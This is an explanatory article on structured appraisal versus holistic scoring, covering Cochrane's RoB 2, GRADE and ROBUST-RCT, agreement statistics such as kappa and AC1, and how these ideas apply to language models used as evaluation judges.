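# Structured appraisal versus overall scores in automated evaluation

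## What does it mean to separate evidence gathering from judgment?

In structured appraisal, an evaluator collects evidence, answers narrow questions about it and only then derives a verdict, recording each step. The alternative is a holistic score, where the evaluator directly gives one overall rating. Medical researchers have long used structured appraisal to decide how far to trust clinical trials. Developers who use language models to evaluate texts now face the same choice between asking the model for a score and making it work through questions first.

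Two raters could assess the same drug trial in different ways. The first reads the report and writes "7 out of 10". The second looks for how the investigators assigned patients to groups and copies out the sentence saying that a pharmacist kept the assignments in sealed, numbered envelopes. She then answers the narrow question of whether the trial concealed its allocation sequence, meaning that nobody who enrolled patients could know which treatment came next. After answering several more such questions, she applies a rule written in advance to rate the trial as having a "low" or "high" risk of bias.

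The question about envelopes matters because a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo can hold back a sicker patient until the real drug comes up, and the two groups then differ before treatment begins. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, a chapter in the handbook of the medical review organisation Cochrane, describe how staff can open unsealed envelopes or hold translucent ones against a bright light. A colleague who reads the second rater's notes can therefore object that sealed envelopes are not necessarily opaque. With only a score of 7, the colleague would have nothing so specific to object to, because the score might reflect the envelopes, the size of the trial or the prestige of the journal.

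The second rater can still be wrong, and her work still requires judgment. Higgins and colleagues describe a large trial, run for a regulator by an experienced trials unit, whose report does not describe its randomization methods. A reviewer may reasonably answer "probably yes" to the question about concealment anyway. The structured rater has divided her judgment into smaller judgments, most of which other people can see.

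Systematic reviews work this way. They gather all the research on a question by a method set in advance, and often pool the results. Flaws in the trials carry over into the pooled result, so reviewers judge each trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting distort its result. They also judge the certainty of evidence, which is how confident one can be in an estimate drawn from all the studies. Most reviewers make this second judgment with a system named GRADE, which includes risk of bias as one input.

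An AI judge is a language model prompted to evaluate a text, an answer or another model's work, often against written criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, gives the usual reason for using AI judges, which is that they cost less and work faster than human graders. It also lists their known faults, including a preference for their own writing and, when they compare two answers, sensitivity to which comes first. Structured appraisal is one proposed remedy for such faults, but it was designed for human readers, so whether it works on language models has to be tested.

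### The steps, and how far apart to keep them

A structured appraisal has three steps: finding the evidence, answering narrow questions about it, and combining the answers into a verdict. These steps can be separated. Decomposition, which replaces one overall question with several narrower ones, changes only the second step.

In AI evaluation, the narrow questions usually take the form of a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. A holistic rubric yields a single overall judgment, an analytic one asks for a separate score on each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic one reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. Only the atomic kind resembles the question about envelopes. A judge that gives an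 answer 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 3 for clarity has formed two impressions instead of one, and it may not have cited any sentence to support either score unless the prompt required it. An evaluator can also copy out a page of careful quotations and then decide on a hunch.

How separate evidence gathering and judgment are depends largely on what the evaluator can see when it gives its verdict. An experimenter can easily control this with a language model by choosing what text goes into each call, but it is hard to control with people, since a reviewer cannot unread a paper. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) set up four versions of a task in which the evaluator chooses the better of two answers.

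In the plain version, the judge reads the context and both answers, explains its reasoning, and picks A, B or a tie. The structured version also uses a single pass, but the judge is prompted to identify criteria and exact evidence from both answers before it chooses. Singh's "evidence lock" uses two calls. The first lists strengths, errors and evidence, with explicit instructions not to choose a winner or hint at one. The program stores the list, and the second call must decide from it alone, without seeing the answers or the conversation that prompted them. In a stricter lock, the model assesses A and B in separate calls, each without access to the other answer, and a third call sees only the two assessments.

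The weakest way to separate evidence gathering from judgment is to ask a model for both in a single pass, with the evidence first. There is some reason to doubt that this separates them at all. A model that reasons before it writes may settle on a winner before it lists any evidence. As Singh notes, the order of the fields in its output does not reveal the order in which it decided. Separate calls partly solve this problem, because the second call can use only the evidence recorded in the first. However, a model that already favours one answer during the first call can still slant that record, and the second call cannot restore omissions or correct skewed wording.

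Another way to separate the jobs is to combine the evaluator's answers by a fixed rule, so that two people who give the same answers must reach the same verdict. RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomized trials, partly works this way. An algorithm proposes the verdict, and reviewers may override it with a written reason. RoB 2 reviewers have a rule and can also read the paper, while Singh's locked judge has no rule and cannot see the paper. Designers can hide the source, fix the rule, or do both, and an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other.

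### Reliability and validity

One of these arrangements is more reliable than another if its ratings are more consistent. Researchers test reliability by having the same rater judge the same material again (intra-rater reliability) or by having different raters judge it independently (inter-rater reliability). Validity is whether the ratings measure what they should, and testing it requires an outside criterion, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Reliable ratings may still be invalid. For example, two raters who both mistrust short reports will agree with each other, but both may be wrong.

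Running the same prompt again is an easy way to test whether an AI judge gives consistent ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) calls this self-consistency and distinguishes it from agreement with people, since a judge can repeat its own ratings and still differ from every human rater. An outside criterion for checking the ratings is harder to find. Most studies use human ratings as the reference standard and compare the model with them using the same formulas they would use for two human raters. A coefficient of 0.6 between two reviewers describes reliability, but researchers offer the same coefficient between a model and a reviewer as evidence of validity. It can be such evidence only to the extent that the human ratings deserve trust.

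Statisticians also use "reliability" in a narrower sense. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) defines agreement as how close the ratings of one object are to each other, and reliability as how well the ratings distinguish objects within a given population. Reliability therefore depends on the sample as well as the rater. If all the trials in a sample are about equally good, even small rating errors are large compared with the differences between trials, so reliability is low even though the raters seldom differ by much.

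Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a consistency coefficient can be a badly misleading measure of a judge's quality. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, marked short science answers against ten-item checklists. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20, a coefficient of how consistently the checklist items rank the answers, was 0.522. Zhu had written the answers to specification and so knew the correct verdict on every item, and the correct verdicts gave 0.523. The match was partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. But in simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A team that took 0.52 as the sign of a mediocre judge would be mistaking a property of the test for a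 fault in the judge.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. Its defect is that guessing earns a good deal of it. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, kappa, which remains the most common statistic in this field:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept the same proportions of low-risk and high-risk labels but assigned them to trials at random. With two labels, it is the product of the raters' shares of "low" plus the product of their shares of "high". The denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance, and the numerator is the agreement above chance that the raters achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse.

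Correcting for chance often lowers agreement substantially. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that strong AI judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time. If the two options were equally common and ties were not allowed, 80% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.6. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which analyzed 541,000 judgments by 21 AI judges, found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge.

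Anyone comparing studies needs to know about a peculiarity of kappa. Suppose two raters label the same 100 trials as low or high risk of bias and agree on 90.

In a balanced sample of 100 trials, the two raters agree that 45 are low and 45 are high. They disagree on the other 10, with the first rater saying low and the second high on five, and the reverse on the other five. Each rater therefore uses each label 50 times. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

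In a lopsided sample, both raters call the same 90 trials low, agree on no high ones, and split on the other 10 as before. Each rater has used "low" 95 times and "high" 5 times. Expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly more than the observed 0.90, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

The negative kappa in this example reflects a real disagreement about which trials are high risk, although many authors treat this drop, the "kappa paradox", as a malfunction. Each rater flagged five trials as high risk, and they never flagged the same one. Given how often each used the two labels, they could not have agreed on fewer than 90 trials. Neither rater's flags support the other's, which matters if the purpose is to find the bad trials. For estimating how often a second opinion would change a trial's label, 90% agreement is the right figure, and −0.05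 gives a poor idea of it.

Kilem Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of the formula but changes the expected term. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some cases and guess on the rest, choosing each label with equal probability. He takes lopsided ratings as a sign that raters did little guessing. With two labels, the expected term becomes 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of ratings with one of the labels. In the lopsided sample, that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

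| | Balanced sample | Lopsided sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "low" | 45 | 90 |
| Both say "high" | 45 | 0 |
| Raters differ | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected term in kappa | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Expected term in AC1 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The same thing happens in real appraisals. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 randomized trials. One item was whether each trial had randomized individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomized individuals, and the evaluators chose "community" 4, 0 and 6 times. The paper reports an observed agreement of 0.842, a kappa of 0.042 and an AC1 of 0.881. (The 0.842 matches unanimity on 48 of the 57 trials; pairwise agreement is about 0.89.) With so few community designs, the kappa estimate is very imprecise, and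 its 95% interval runs from −1 to 1. When the same evaluators sorted the trials into good and poor quality, a split of roughly three to two, kappa was 0.735 and AC1 was 0.750.

Zec and colleagues conclude that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two independent raters with the same rate of positive labels would disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As a result, AC1 rises as ratings grow more lopsided, which is when agreement is easiest to reach. Two raters who each label 90% of cases positive, and who disagree as often as those rates allow, get an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11. Even raters whose labels have no association can get an AC1 close to 1.

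The objection seems right about AC1, which is a poor guide to whether raters can identify the rare category. A high AC1 beside a near-zero kappa is a reason to check the raw counts. But the objection doesn't show that kappa's definition of chance is the correct one. Vanbelle and colleagues list several definitions in use, including one in which every label is equally likely. Under that definition, both samples in the table score 0.80.

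### Ordered verdicts and numerical scores

Risk-of-bias verdicts often have more than two ordered levels, such as low, some concerns, and high. Plain kappa penalizes a disagreement between low and high the same as one between low and some concerns. Weighted kappa penalizes disagreements according to how far apart the verdicts are. On a three-level scale, a one-step disagreement gets half the penalty of a two-step disagreement with linear weights, and a quarter with quadratic weights.

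The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. Vanbelle and colleagues work through a study in which two experts classed 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. They agreed on 23 and were one step apart on the other 10. Kappa is 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic ones. Weighting can also lower kappa. Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, recomputed a radiologist's agreement with a reference standard on how 31 patients' tumours had responded to treatment. Five of the 14 disagreements spanned the whole scale, and kappa fell from 0.22 without weights to 0.20 with linear weights and 0.18 with quadratic ones. The published figure had been 0.30. If a paper reports "kappa" without naming the weights, readers can't tell which version it used. AC2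 applies the same kind of weighting to AC1.

For numerical scores such as 7 out of 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. The rest comes from the raters and from noise. Quadratic weighted kappa estimates essentially the same quantity once the sample exceeds about 20. When a third expert joined the heart-rate study, the quadratic kappa was 0.70, so about 70% of the variance in the ratings came from differences between the patients.

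There are several intraclass correlations, however, and their values can be quite different. If an AI judge scores every report exactly one point below the human reviewer, the correlation for consistency is perfect because it ignores the offset, while the one for absolute agreement is lower. The figure can also describe either a single rater or the average of several. Geijer and colleagues warn that nobody can interpret an intraclass correlation unless the paper reports its settings.

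Many papers describe their coefficients in words, using cut-offs that Landis and Koch suggested for kappa and admitted were arbitrary. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists them as poor agreement for values of 0 or below, slight for values above 0 and up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Under these cut-offs, the lopsided sample has "poor" agreement on kappa and "almost perfect" agreement on AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that the labels should never be applied to AC1, and Vanbelle and colleagues would drop them altogether. They recommend reporting the distribution of ratings, with one measure of raw agreement and one corrected for chance.

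Geijer and colleagues hold that kappas from different studies can be compared only broadly, because kappa depends so heavily on the mix of ratings. Comparing two methods on the same trials is safer, but a structured tool may itself change the mix. If its rule rates nearly every trial "high risk", kappa can fall even though the raters disagree no more often than they did when they gave an overall impression.

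## How do risk-of-bias and certainty tools turn facts into a verdict?

RoB 2 and GRADE each have set steps for turning facts into a verdict, but reviewers still make choices that no rule settles.

### One result, five domains, 22 questions

A RoB 2 verdict applies to one numerical result, such as the difference in pain between two groups after 12 weeks, so a trial with several outcomes may need several verdicts. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), who introduced the tool in *RoB 2*, explain that the risk of bias can differ between outcomes. A patient who knows that she received the placebo may rate her pain as worse, but opinions don't affect a count of deaths. The risk can also differ between time points. In Cochrane's example, a trial's mortality result is at low risk of bias at the end of treatment but at high risk two years later. Reviewers therefore have to choose which results to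 assess, and Higgins and colleagues warn them in the handbook chapter not to base that choice on the likely verdicts.

Reviewers also specify which effect they want to estimate. Most want the effect of assignment, which compares everyone in the drug group with everyone in the placebo group, including people who never took their tablets. The alternative is the effect of adhering to the treatment. For the effect of assignment, RoB 2 has 22 signalling questions, which are narrow, mostly factual, and used to reach the verdict. They fall into five domains, one for each source of bias.

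| Domain | Questions | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization process | 3 | Random sequence, concealment, suspicious differences between the groups at the start |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 7 | Who knew the assignments, departures from the protocol, whether the analysis kept patients in their assigned groups |
| Missing outcome data | 4 | How much is missing, and whether patients with bad (or good) outcomes were likelier to go missing |
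| Measurement of the outcome | 5 | Suitability of the method, and whether knowing the treatment could sway whoever did the measuring |
| Selection of the reported result | 3 | Whether investigators followed a plan or picked the result they liked |

Reviewers rarely answer all 22 questions, because many apply only after a particular answer to an earlier one. The options are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information. "Probably" means that the reviewer inferred the answer instead of finding firm evidence for it. The algorithms treat "probably yes" as "yes" and "probably no" as "no", so readers can tell whether a "low" verdict rests on inferences or quotations only by opening the record.

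The official guidance, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019), reserves the answer "No information" for reports that lack the details and also give no reasonable basis for a "probably" answer. Its effect depends on the question. If the question is about a sign of trouble, such as a suspicious difference between the groups, "No information" counts as no sign of trouble. It counts against the trial if the question is about something that any report should include, such as how many patients dropped out.

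### A trial with envelopes

In a hypothetical trial of a painkiller for knee arthritis, investigators randomized 240 patients to the drug or an identical placebo, and neither patients nor staff knew who was taking which. Patients rated their own pain on a scale from 0 to 100, and the result being assessed is the difference in pain after 12 weeks.

According to the trial report, a computer generated the allocation sequence, and a hospital pharmacist kept the assignments in sealed, numbered envelopes. A table shows that the two groups had similar ages and pain levels at the start. The reviewer now answers the three questions of the randomization domain.

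*Was the allocation sequence random?* Yes. Computer-generated random numbers are one of the examples in the guidance.

The reviewer answers "probably yes" to the question of whether the sequence was concealed until patients had joined the trial and received their assignments. The guidance requires envelopes to be opaque, numbered in sequence and sealed with a tamper-proof seal, and staff should open each one only after irreversibly assigning it to a patient. The report mentions the seals and numbers, but not whether the envelopes were opaque or when staff opened them. The reviewer reasons that a pharmacist with no part in recruitment would probably have followed these steps properly.

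Reviewers judge whether differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem with randomization. Under the guidance, small differences don't count as a problem, since they arise by chance. Reviewers look for imbalances like the one in a 1948 trial of anticoagulants after heart attacks, which gave the drug to patients admitted on odd dates and usual care to those admitted on even dates. The groups ended up with 589 and 442 patients, which suggests that doctors steered people towards the odd dates.

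The algorithm then gives a proposed verdict. In the table below, "yes" includes "probably yes" and "no" includes "probably no".

| Sequence random? | Concealed? | Suspicious differences? | Proposed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no information | Yes | No or no information | Low |
| No | Yes | No or no information | Some concerns |
| Any answer | Yes | Yes | Some concerns |
| Any answer | No information | No or no information | Some concerns |
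| Any answer | No information | Yes | High |
| Any answer | No | Any answer | High |

(The official mapping table leaves out the second row. The verdict there comes from the written criteria in the same document.)

The painkiller trial fits the first row, so its proposed verdict is "low". Suppose a second reviewer gives the same answers except on concealment. She thinks "sealed, numbered envelopes" could describe good or bad practice, so she answers "no information", and the verdict becomes "some concerns". A third reviewer has reason to suspect that staff could read the assignments through the paper, so he answers "probably no". That makes the verdict "high", whatever the other two answers are.

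Each of the three questions can be answered yes, no or no information, which gives 27 combinations. Four lead to "low", 11 to "some concerns" and 12 to "high". All four "low" combinations require a "yes" on concealment, and a "no" on concealment is the only single answer that is enough to make the domain "high". The domain's rating therefore depends mostly on a fact that trial reports often omit, so reviewers have to infer it for many trials. Higgins and colleagues cite a review that found adequate reporting of concealment in 45% of trials (393 of 876) in journals that endorse CONSORT, a reporting standard for trials, and in 22% (329 of 1,520) in other journals.

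Reviewers must also answer each question independently of the others. If a trial describes sound methods but its groups differ alarmingly, the answers on sequence and concealment should follow the description, and only the third answer, on group differences, should reflect the problem. The algorithm's proposed judgment for that combination is "some concerns". According to the guidance, reviewers have considerable room for judgment here, and one who investigates may settle on "low" or "high" instead.

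### From five domains to one verdict

Three of the other four domains are easy to judge in this trial. The risk of bias from deviations from the intended interventions is low because nobody knew the assignments and the analysis kept all patients in their assigned groups. The risk from outcome measurement is also low, since patients count as the assessors for a pain questionnaire and did not know their treatment. The risk from selective reporting is low because the investigators followed a plan they had registered before seeing the data.

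Missing data are harder to judge. Pain scores are available for 222 of the 240 patients, or 92.5%. Under the guidance, 95% will often be enough for a continuous outcome, so the reviewer answers "probably no" to whether data were available for nearly all patients. The investigators ran no analysis to test how much the missing scores might affect the result. The reviewer must then decide whether a patient's absence *could* depend on their pain (probably yes, since people in pain may give up on a trial) and whether it is *likely* to have done so. Ten patients left the drug group and eight left the placebo group, for similar reasons, so she answers "probably no". These answers give the domain a verdict of "some concerns". If 16 of the 18 had left the drug group, she would probably have answered "probably yes", and the verdict would have been "high".

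The choice between "some concerns" and "high" in the measurement domain also depends on the difference between "could" and "likely". If the same trial were unblinded, patients' knowledge of their treatment could have influenced their pain ratings. To decide whether it likely did, the reviewer would have to judge how strongly the patients believed in the drug, with no numerical threshold separating possible from likely influence.

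The overall verdict follows the worst domain. A result is at low risk only if all five domains are low, and one "high" makes the whole result high. Good marks elsewhere do not offset a bad one, as they would in an average. Several domains with "some concerns" may also add up to "high", if the reviewers decide that together they substantially lower confidence in the result. In the painkiller trial, the answer about the envelopes has these effects:

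| Was the sequence concealed? | Randomization | Missing data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably yes | Low | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| No information | Some concerns | Some concerns | Some concerns, or high if reviewers think the two add up |
| Probably no | High | Some concerns | High |

The official rule does not specify how many concerns add up to "high", so some teams set their own number. *Intermittent Fasting for the Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease Risks* rated a trial "high" when three or more domains had "some concerns". By that rule the middle row would stay at "some concerns", but another team could set its limit at two and rate the same answers "high".

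Reviewers may override any proposed verdict if they record a reason. This power matters because, under the worst-domain rule, a "high" in one domain makes the whole result high risk. As Higgins and colleagues explain in the handbook, a domain should therefore be rated "high" only if the problem is serious enough to justify that result. When the algorithm proposes "high", reviewers should check whether the flaw is that serious, and override the proposal if it isn't. The guidance gives some grounds for doing so in the randomization domain. Poor concealment matters less if the patients all have a similar outlook, or if nobody involved has strong beliefs about which treatment is better, because doctors then have little reason to steer patients into one group. Two reviewers who agree on every fact may therefore give different verdicts if only one of them overrides the proposal.

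### ROBUST-RCT and the case for simplicity

With RoB 1, reviewers judged the risk in each domain directly. Sterne and colleagues added the signalling questions to make assessments easier and to improve agreement between reviewers. Other methodologists think the new structure made the work harder. Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, complain that a domain can have up to seven questions and that some terms are hard to understand, such as "deviations from the intended intervention that arose because of the trial context".

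A departure from the protocol may count against a trial's result if it happened because patients were in a trial, as when those in the control group feel unlucky and obtain the drug elsewhere. It doesn't count if patients stop taking their tablets as patients outside trials do. A reviewer has to tell these cases apart from a report that may not give the reasons, and Wang and colleagues point out that the reviewer is often one of the less experienced members of the team.

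Pacheco and Riera (2025), in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, recall a 2018 RoB 2 workshop in Edinburgh where the audience could not agree on how to approach the randomization domain after two hours of discussion. This is a single anecdote, and the workshop predates the final version of the tool. They also note that Cochrane warned in its first guidance, in 1994, that more complex scoring systems took longer and had not proved more reliable. The next section covers measurements of how consistently reviewers apply RoB 2.

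ROBUST-RCT has six core items: sequence generation, allocation concealment, the blinding of patients, of healthcare providers and of outcome assessors, and data left out of the analysis. Each item has two steps. The reviewer first establishes whether the trial had the safeguard, then judges how much risk of bias follows. For the first five items, first-step answers run from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". Second-step ratings run from "definitely low" to "definitely high" risk, with no middle option. Eight further items are optional.

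Blinding shows why the two steps are useful. If the staff who record a trial's outcomes know which treatment each patient received, the answer to "were outcome assessors blinded?" is "definitely no". But under the form in *Risk Of Bias instrument for Use in SysTematic reviews-for Randomized Controlled Trials* (Wang, 2025), the risk is "definitely low" if the outcome is death from any cause and "definitely high" if it is a symptom score that takes considerable judgment. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier tools often combined the two questions, which left reviewers unsure which one they were answering. Users of RoB 1, for example, were confused about whether an unblinded trial was automatically at high risk. Separating the steps also lets a team give the first to a junior reviewer and the second to a senior one.

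The two steps are only partly separate. For sequence generation and concealment, they share one set of instructions because the form allows no further judgment between them. A reviewer who ticks "probably yes" for concealment also ticks "probably low" for risk.

The form settles the argument about the envelopes in the painkiller trial. Envelopes that may or may not have been opaque count as "probably yes" in a drug trial where patients and providers were blinded, and as "probably no" in an unblinded trial. The reviewer does not have to guess what the pharmacist did. Two people who read the same sentence should give the same answer, but their agreement does not guarantee that the envelopes were opaque.

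For missing data, the form instead leaves blanks for the percentages that separate the four levels of risk, and each review team fills them in. The painkiller trial, which lacks data for 7.5% of its patients, passes if a team sets the boundary between "probably low" and "probably high" at 10% but fails if the team sets it at 5%. Teams can also postpone this judgment until they have pooled the trials, then test whether the pooled result holds under pessimistic assumptions about the patients with missing data.

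In the October 2025 talk *Assessing risk of bias in randomized trials*, RoB 2's lead author called the new tool a backwards step and said there is no meaningful way to set such percentages (Sterne, 2025). A fixed cut-off treats a 7.5% loss the same whether a measuring device broke, which may be harmless, or the patients in most pain left, which may be harmful. This criticism seems right about validity, but a fixed cut-off has the advantage that everyone on a team will reach the same verdict, whereas RoB 2 reviewers may differ about why patients left.

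Sterne also argued that ROBUST-RCT is more complex than it looks. To judge whether a lack of blinding caused bias, the reviewer must consider whether patients' expectations influenced the outcome and whether patients sought other treatments that affected it. Sterne rewrote these considerations as yes-or-no questions and invited the audience to draw the algorithm. On blinding, at least, the new tool seems to require much the same judgments, with less guidance on how to combine them. Sterne also doubted that they were the right judgments. In one of his examples, a trial compares an invasive procedure for coronary disease with conservative treatment, and 40% of the conservative group have the procedure. This fits the ROBUST-RCT definition of an additional treatment that could affect the outcome, but it need not bias an estimate of the effect of being assigned to a treatment.

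Both his criticisms and the complaints about RoB 2 come from interested parties. Wang and colleagues tested their tool by having 15 junior reviewers each apply a draft to one trial while thinking aloud. Four of the first five made mistakes on an item about whether the analysis kept patients in their assigned groups, and the developers dropped that item from the core list. Later testers assessed the core items correctly, judged against two developers' answers. This is good evidence that the instructions became clearer, but the test did not include RoB 2, so it can't show which tool gives more consistent verdicts.

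ROBUST-RCT also has no rule for an overall verdict, so users have to supply their own. *Effects of resistance training on frailty-related outcomes*, a review of exercise trials in older people, classed a trial as high risk if any item was rated "probably high" or "definitely high". Sterne asked how reviewers should use assessments without an overall verdict in GRADE, which requires a judgment about all the trials together.

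Neither tool suits other kinds of study. ROBINS-I covers non-randomized studies of treatments, and its second version adds algorithms that suggest judgments from the answers to signalling questions (Cochrane, 2025). QUADAS-2 covers studies of how accurately a test diagnoses a disease. AMSTAR 2 is a 16-item checklist for appraising systematic reviews.

### GRADE: from many trials to a level of certainty

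GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so the same set of trials may give high certainty about pain and low certainty about rare side effects. The starting level depends on the design of the studies. Randomized trials start at high and non-randomized studies at low, because in the latter the people who received a treatment may have differed from the others from the outset. (Reviewers who use ROBINS-I may start non-randomized studies at high, but the risk of such differences will then usually cost them two levels.)

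Certainty can be rated down for five reasons: risk of bias; inconsistency, where the studies disagree; indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the review's question; imprecision, where the pooled estimate is too uncertain; and publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results may have stayed unpublished. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two.

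Suppose the reviewers find eight placebo-controlled trials of the painkiller, including the one with the envelopes. In the pooled result, patients on the drug report 8 points less pain on the 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 14. Before starting, the reviewers had decided that patients would care about a difference of at least 5 points.

| Reason to rate down | What the reviewers find | Certainty afterwards |
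|---|---|---|
| (Starting level) | Randomized trials | High |
| Risk of bias | Six trials, with about four fifths of the weight, are at high risk because many more patients left the drug group than the placebo group | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | Effects vary in size, but all favour the drug and their intervals overlap | Moderate |
| Indirectness | Patients, dose and outcome match the question | Moderate |
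| Imprecision | The interval includes benefits both smaller and larger than 5 points | Low |
| Publication bias | Trial registries show no missing trials | Low |

The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the judgment goes into deciding what counts as serious. The reviewers might have called the missing data very serious and taken off two levels, which would have brought the final rating to very low. Or they might have asked whether the drug reduces pain at all, rather than by an amount that matters. The whole interval lies above zero, so they would not have rated down for imprecision, and the evidence would have stayed at moderate. The same eight trials and pooled estimate can therefore be rated moderate, low or very low, depending on choices that competent reviewers could defend.

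The reviewers could also have pooled only the two trials that were not at high risk. That would remove the reason to rate down for bias, but with far fewer patients the interval would probably widen, and they might rate down further for imprecision.

The dispute over the envelopes hardly matters at this stage. If the reviewers had answered "probably no" on concealment, seven of the eight trials would have been at high risk instead of six, and they would probably still have lowered the certainty rating by one level. The scale is coarse, so many small disagreements don't change the rating. But when the trials split more evenly between low and high risk, a single answer about one large trial may decide whether the rating for the whole body of evidence drops a level.

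Reviewers can also rate certainty up for three reasons, mainly with non-randomized studies. First, the effect may be so large that other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain it. By convention, reviewers may rate up one level if a treatment at least halves or doubles a risk, and two levels for a fivefold change. Second, the effect may grow with the dose. Third, the likely distortions may all work against the observed effect, as when the sicker patients received the drug and still did better than the rest. Reviewers should not rate up when the studies have serious flaws.

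### Certainty is not advice

GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation to prescribe the drug. A guideline panel rates the recommendation as strong or weak (some panels say "conditional"). The panel considers the certainty of the evidence along with the size of the benefits and harms, what patients value, and often the cost.

High certainty can therefore accompany a weak recommendation. Suppose large new trials established beyond reasonable doubt that the painkiller reduces pain by 8 points and causes nausea in a third of patients. Some patients would accept that trade-off and others would not, so the panel should leave the choice to them. Conversely, a panel may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if patients would probably die without it and it does little harm. A single low score would not show whether a treatment works poorly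 or nobody has tested it well.

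## Do human raters agree more with a structured tool than with an overall impression?

In the most direct test, raters agreed with each other much more when they used a structured tool than when they gave an overall impression. Other studies of structured tools have found anything from almost no agreement to strong agreement, but most didn't collect overall impressions for comparison, so they can't show whether the structure helped.

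### An impression first, then GRADE

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 25 people to rate the quality of the evidence on 16 outcomes. Ten were students of health research methodology, and 15 were members of the GRADE working group. After two training exercises, the raters worked alone. They recorded their initial impression as a single global rating, then graded the same evidence using GRADE.

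For two raters, the reliability of overall impressions was 0.31 among the students (95% interval 0.21 to 0.42) and 0.27 among members of the group behind GRADE (0.19 to 0.37). The reliability of GRADE ratings was 0.66 among the students (0.56 to 0.75) and 0.72 among the members (0.61 to 0.79). The members' impressions were no more consistent than the students', but both groups were much more consistent when they used GRADE.

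These figures need some care, because they don't seem to be kappas. They behave like the reliability of two raters' *average*, which is higher than the reliability of one rater because some of the raters' errors cancel out. If a single rater has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Working backwards from 0.66 gives 0.49 for a single rater, and from there the formula predicts 0.74 for three raters and 0.80 for four. Mustafa and colleagues report 0.74 and 0.79. Starting from 0.72, a single rater has 0.56 and the predictions are 0.79 and 0.84, against reported values of 0.80 and 0.84. The match is too close to be a coincidence. (It works only if the order of the two groups changes somewhere in the paper's abstract, so it is uncertain which group reached 0.66 and which 0.72.)

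The figure to compare with a kappa between two reviewers is therefore about 0.5, not 0.7. If the impression scores are the same kind of coefficient, they fall too, to 0.18 and 0.16. GRADE's advantage remains after the correction and is proportionally larger, since a single rater's reliability is roughly three times as high with GRADE.

Part of the gain may have other explanations. Everyone gave their impression first, so they had already reviewed the evidence once when they applied GRADE. A second look might have made their ratings more consistent with any method, and the study had no group that gave its impression twice. The fixed order could also have worked against GRADE, because someone who has just written down "low" may be reluctant to let the procedure lead to "high", which would have preserved the original disagreements.

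A bigger concern is training, because the study compared a practised method with an unpractised one. Mustafa and colleagues' conclusion is about trained people using GRADE, but a team could also train people to give consistent impressions, for example by discussing what "high" and "low" evidence look like until everyone means the same thing. Members of the working group were also rating with their own system, which makes them a favourable test of it. The students are a better guide to ordinary reviewers, and their reliability also at least doubled, whichever of the two GRADE figures is theirs.

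GRADE's starting levels may also have contributed. They depend only on study design, so in any sample that mixes randomized and non-randomized studies, raters will agree to some extent before exercising any judgment. This agreement is a benefit of having a rule, but it would be little evidence of how consistently people judge imprecision or indirectness.

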